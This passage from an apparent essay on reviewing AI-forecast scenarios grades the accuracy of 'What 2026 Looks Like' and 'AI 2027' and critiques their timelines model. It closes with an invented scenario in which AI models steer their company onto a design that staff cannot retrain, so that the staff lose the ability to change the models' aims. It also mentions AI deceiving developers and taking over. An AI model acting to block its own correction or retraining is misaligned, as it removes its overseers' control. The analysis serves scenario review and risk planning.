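*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes two companies that applied several of these criteria. Fazer, a Finnish food company, wrote about six futures and then dropped a few that were too similar to the others or had too little to do with the assumptions it wanted to question. Unum, a British insurer, merged stories that led to similar outcomes. It had used AI to find sources, so its staff went back to the original documents to judge whether they were credible.

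A review could go like this:

1. Write down the scenario's purpose and end state before judging anything else.
2. List the load-bearing details.
3. Have two people apply the tests separately and name the step at which the scenario fails.
4. Where they disagree, ask each for the fact or response they had in mind, and put it to the author.
5. List the claims with dates, and grade each one when its date has passed.

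Reviewers can agree on most of a story's steps by chance. If two people each pass 80 percent of the steps at random, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, of them. If real reviewers agree on only 70 percent, that is little better than chance, and the tests are too vague.

The criteria also matter more for some purposes than for others.

| Purpose | What matters most | Why |
|---|---|---|
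| Show that an outcome is possible | Internal consistency | A story that contradicts itself doesn't describe a possible world |
| Explain a mechanism | Plausibility of every step | One unexplained step breaks the mechanism |
| Predict | Traceable assumptions | Readers need to know what to revise when a claim turns out wrong |
| Test a policy | Relevance, plausibility | The story must include the responses that real people would try |
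| Estimate a risk | Difference, traceable assumptions | Overlapping stories count the same danger twice |
| Persuade | Traceable assumptions | Readers can then check what moved them |

### Plausible or probable

Ramirez and Lang, who teach scenario planning at Oxford, hold that a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". They start from what they call the ghost scenario, the future that managers already assume without saying so. Unum's executives, for example, mostly expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI. At a workshop, groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI would create skilled jobs or displace workers widely, and had to map events that could lead to a particular outcome by 2040. If the organisers had asked for odds first, the executives would probably have favoured the future they already expected and paid little attention to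 the rest. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that under deep uncertainty nobody can judge what is probable.

Forecasters argue that people can't avoid judging when AGI will arrive. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which Lifland wrote with Kokotajlo, gives the example of somebody deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over a career. A student who dismisses AGI as too speculative to consider has in effect assumed that it is far away. Preparing for "extreme uncertainty" still requires a judgment about how likely AGI is in the near term. Spreading its probability evenly over the next 1,000 years gives a 0.3 percent chance that it arrives during a three-year degree, but giving some weight to what AI executives expect could easily raise that to 10 percent.

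Lifland is right that a decision like this implies odds. Scenario planners also make rough judgements of probability when they choose what to leave out. A chocolate maker that writes a scenario about failed cocoa harvests, but none in which everybody gives up chocolate overnight, has judged the second too unlikely to include. But the Oxford rule is still useful early on. A reviewer can use the plausibility test to decide whether a story belongs in a set, and ask for odds when somebody has to spend money based on it.

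### How *What 2026 Looks Like* scored

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a forum user called Jonny graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 from Kokotajlo's 2021 story.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post gives totals of 8 and 6 for the last two columns, which is an error in addition.)

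So 54 percent of the claims were right, or 67 percent with half credit for the middle column. The State of AI Report, which makes predictions each year for the next twelve months and grades them publicly, has 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 48 percent right and 57 percent with half credit. Kokotajlo did better while predicting up to three years ahead, but the two sets of claims may not be equally hard, since his include easy ones such as "the hype is building" in 2022.

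His accuracy fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024, which is to be expected when each year of a story builds on the last.

One of the best predictions was that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recover the cost of training a model within about a year. He wrote this more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Two of the worst were that the hype would fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. Jonny's impression was that the technical claims were more accurate than the claims about society.

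Jonny spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Kokotajlo's co-author Lifland. Another reader might well have given different scores. Jonny counted the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive hits. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, objected that companies did train some bigger ones. Both readings are fair because the claim doesn't say how much bigger counts as "substantially".

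In that interview Kokotajlo reviewed the later years himself. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and the real number was well over a billion. His largest miss was probably on propaganda. In the story, AI persuasion and censorship divide the internet until liberals and conservatives use entirely separate technology. He conceded he was probably wrong about this, but added that the people who could measure the effect of political bots don't publish their results.

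Collier asked how much this record should make people believe *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* covers less time than the earlier story but includes more technological revolutions, among them an intelligence explosion, so success in forecasting chatbots and agents is only modest evidence about the rest.

### *AI 2027* against events

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, converted each numerical claim into a pace, where 100 percent means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 50 percent means half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65 percent. If that pace continued, an event set 20 months after the scenario's publication would happen after about 31 months.

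| Claim about 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI companies reach a value of $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached it by October |
| AI completes longer and longer coding tasks | 104% of the pace of the curve the team intended, 66% of the pace of the one it published |
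| AI speeds up AI research | Well behind |

The team had published the wrong curve for coding tasks by mistake. Readers could judge the forecast only by the curve they saw, so 66 percent is the fairer score.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category and got between 58 and 66 percent, but averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75 and a median of 84. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centres, while the speed-up of AI research was only 17 percent of what the team had predicted. The objection is serious because that speed-up drives the rest of the story. A member of the team replied that the leading companies' revenue, a better sign of real usefulness, had since passed the forecast.

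By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace higher, at 70 to 90 percent, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. However, they had removed some old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the story had done badly. Some of the rise may come from that change.

The story's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. The next section, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects or prioritized acquiring computing power, both of which it does in the story. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI. The team suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this. That may be true, but a grader who changes a measure after a miss should report the result on both.

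### The model behind the date

*AI 2027* came with a mathematical model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", which the scenario's *Timelines Forecast* defines as an AI that can do the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast. The computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025).

One version of the model extrapolates the length of coding task that an AI can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. This length starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double. In the "superexponential" variant, which has about 40 percent of the weight, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on. The sum of this infinite series is 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity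 in less than four years.

The model's forecast barely depends on the starting length. When a Reddit user set it to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely time for a superhuman coder to arrive.

The result depends heavily on the 10 percent figure. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the one before, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months. At 15 percent, it would take 30 months. Yet the original model included no uncertainty in this number, and titotal could find no good reason for choosing it. Titotal also says that the authors had hardly tested the model against past data, and that their description didn't match their code in places.

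Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted part of this and paid titotal $500. Fixing one bug moved the median back by nine months. All the corrections together, including some from another critic and a few of their own, moved Lifland's median for that version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

But they defended the steepening curve and said they should have given it more weight. They measure tasks by how long humans take, so an AI that can do everything humans can do has no upper limit on the length of its tasks, and the curve has to reach infinity at some point. This is a reason to expect some steepening curve, but it doesn't support the 10 percent figure or any particular date. With the bug fixed, the curve fits the past fairly well, but Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute this to luck because they hadn't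 checked the fit before publishing.

How much this matters depends partly on how closely a forecasting model has to match past data. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thezvi thinks titotal sometimes asks for too much. Still, the AI 2027 team used the model to argue that 2027 was a plausible date, and the corrected model supported that date much less strongly. The critique doesn't address what happens in the story after the superhuman coder arrives. It was possible only because the team had published its code and offered to pay for corrections. Most scenario writers do less to make their assumptions traceable.

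### Later, earlier, and back to 2027

The team released a new model at the end of December 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the forecast for fully autonomous coding had moved from 2027 into the 2030s and that superintelligence was now expected in 2034. It also quoted Kokotajlo's own prediction of "around 2030" without saying what he expected to happen then. Readers can compare such dates only if they know which milestone each refers to.

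| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | The system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

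The next table gives the two main forecasters' medians.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the December revision | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

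In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. But after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one. If task length doubles every four months, as he then estimated, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months.

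The November change followed a report by METR on Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI alone makes progress 1 + (0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.7, times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this speed is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of reaching it by November below 4 percent.

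All the forecasters behind that update now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR had cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

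A forecast can reasonably move in both directions. If a team only ever moved its dates later, readers could predict the next revision and would do better to apply it at once. But the size of the changes shows that a single date is of little use. In August, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 90 percent chance by October 2070. Readers who relied on that range would have been much better prepared for November's news than those who relied on his median of January 2030.

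The new forecasts will also be harder to grade, because they apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the authors are calling for such a slowdown. If that happens and 2027 passes uneventfully, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecasts were right.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Counting a scenario's correct predictions doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a good explanation. *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted that useful AI agents would arrive in 2025, but it said companies would get them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. As Kokotajlo told Collier, companies instead trained models on mathematics, coding and web research. A government that restricted training on games because of the scenario would not have delayed these agents.

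*AI 2027* had the opposite problem. Its central mechanism is that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. In February 2026 this speedup was so far behind schedule that a critic could reasonably treat it as the story's main failure. By November it was ahead of schedule. The dates were wrong both times, but METR's finding is good evidence that the first link, from better AI to faster research, is real. It is much weaker evidence for the later chapters, in which the systems deceive their developers and take over.

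A reviewer can tell a wrong sequence of events from wrong dates by checking whether the step just before the outcome happened. If it didn't and the outcome came anyway, the author was right for the wrong reasons and needs to rewrite the sequence. If the steps are happening in the right order but early or late, the author can keep most of the sequence and change the dates. For example, Kokotajlo placed the start of the fight between America and China over chips in 2024, but it began in 2022, so only the date needs to change.

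In a scenario about a danger, how the failure happens usually matters more than when it happens. A company that prepares for the right failure two years early wastes some money, but it has no protection if it prepares for a different failure from the one that occurs.

### Marking the invented case

Suppose the author of the invented case submits the version that ends in October, to help the board decide whether to pay for a human retraining team. The end state is that nobody on the staff can change the models' aims within thirty days. Two reviewers apply the tests and agree on these marks:

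| Criterion | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Fail | The company could reinstall the retraining software it used in March |
| Internal consistency | Pass | No two dates or events conflict |
| Relevance | Pass | A board that believed the story would be more willing to pay for the team |
| Difference | Pass | In the July version the staff catch the problem and recover |
| Traceable assumptions | Pass | The author has labelled the guesses as guesses |

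The failure is easy to miss. By October nobody understands the retraining software, but the staff understood the March version, and software companies routinely keep old versions of their code. The staff could reinstall the March version and start retraining the same week.

Giving the models a reason to make the old code useless is a better repair than having somebody delete it, because somebody would then have to delete the backups too. In June the models propose a new internal design for their successors that costs half as much to run. The managers accept it, and the March software cannot train a model built that way. The staff could still retrain the March model, but by October the company's customers depend on things that only the newer models can do.

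This adds a detail that the outcome depends on, so the author has to estimate its probability. If there is an 80 percent chance that the managers accept a design their own staff cannot retrain, the probability of the whole chain falls from 33 to 26 percent.

The repair also changes the advice to the board. In the first draft, any team that knew how to retrain a model would have helped, but in the repaired story, a team that spent the summer practising on the March model would be useless by October. The board would therefore need to pay for the team and also bar the company from adopting a new design until the team has retrained a model built on it.
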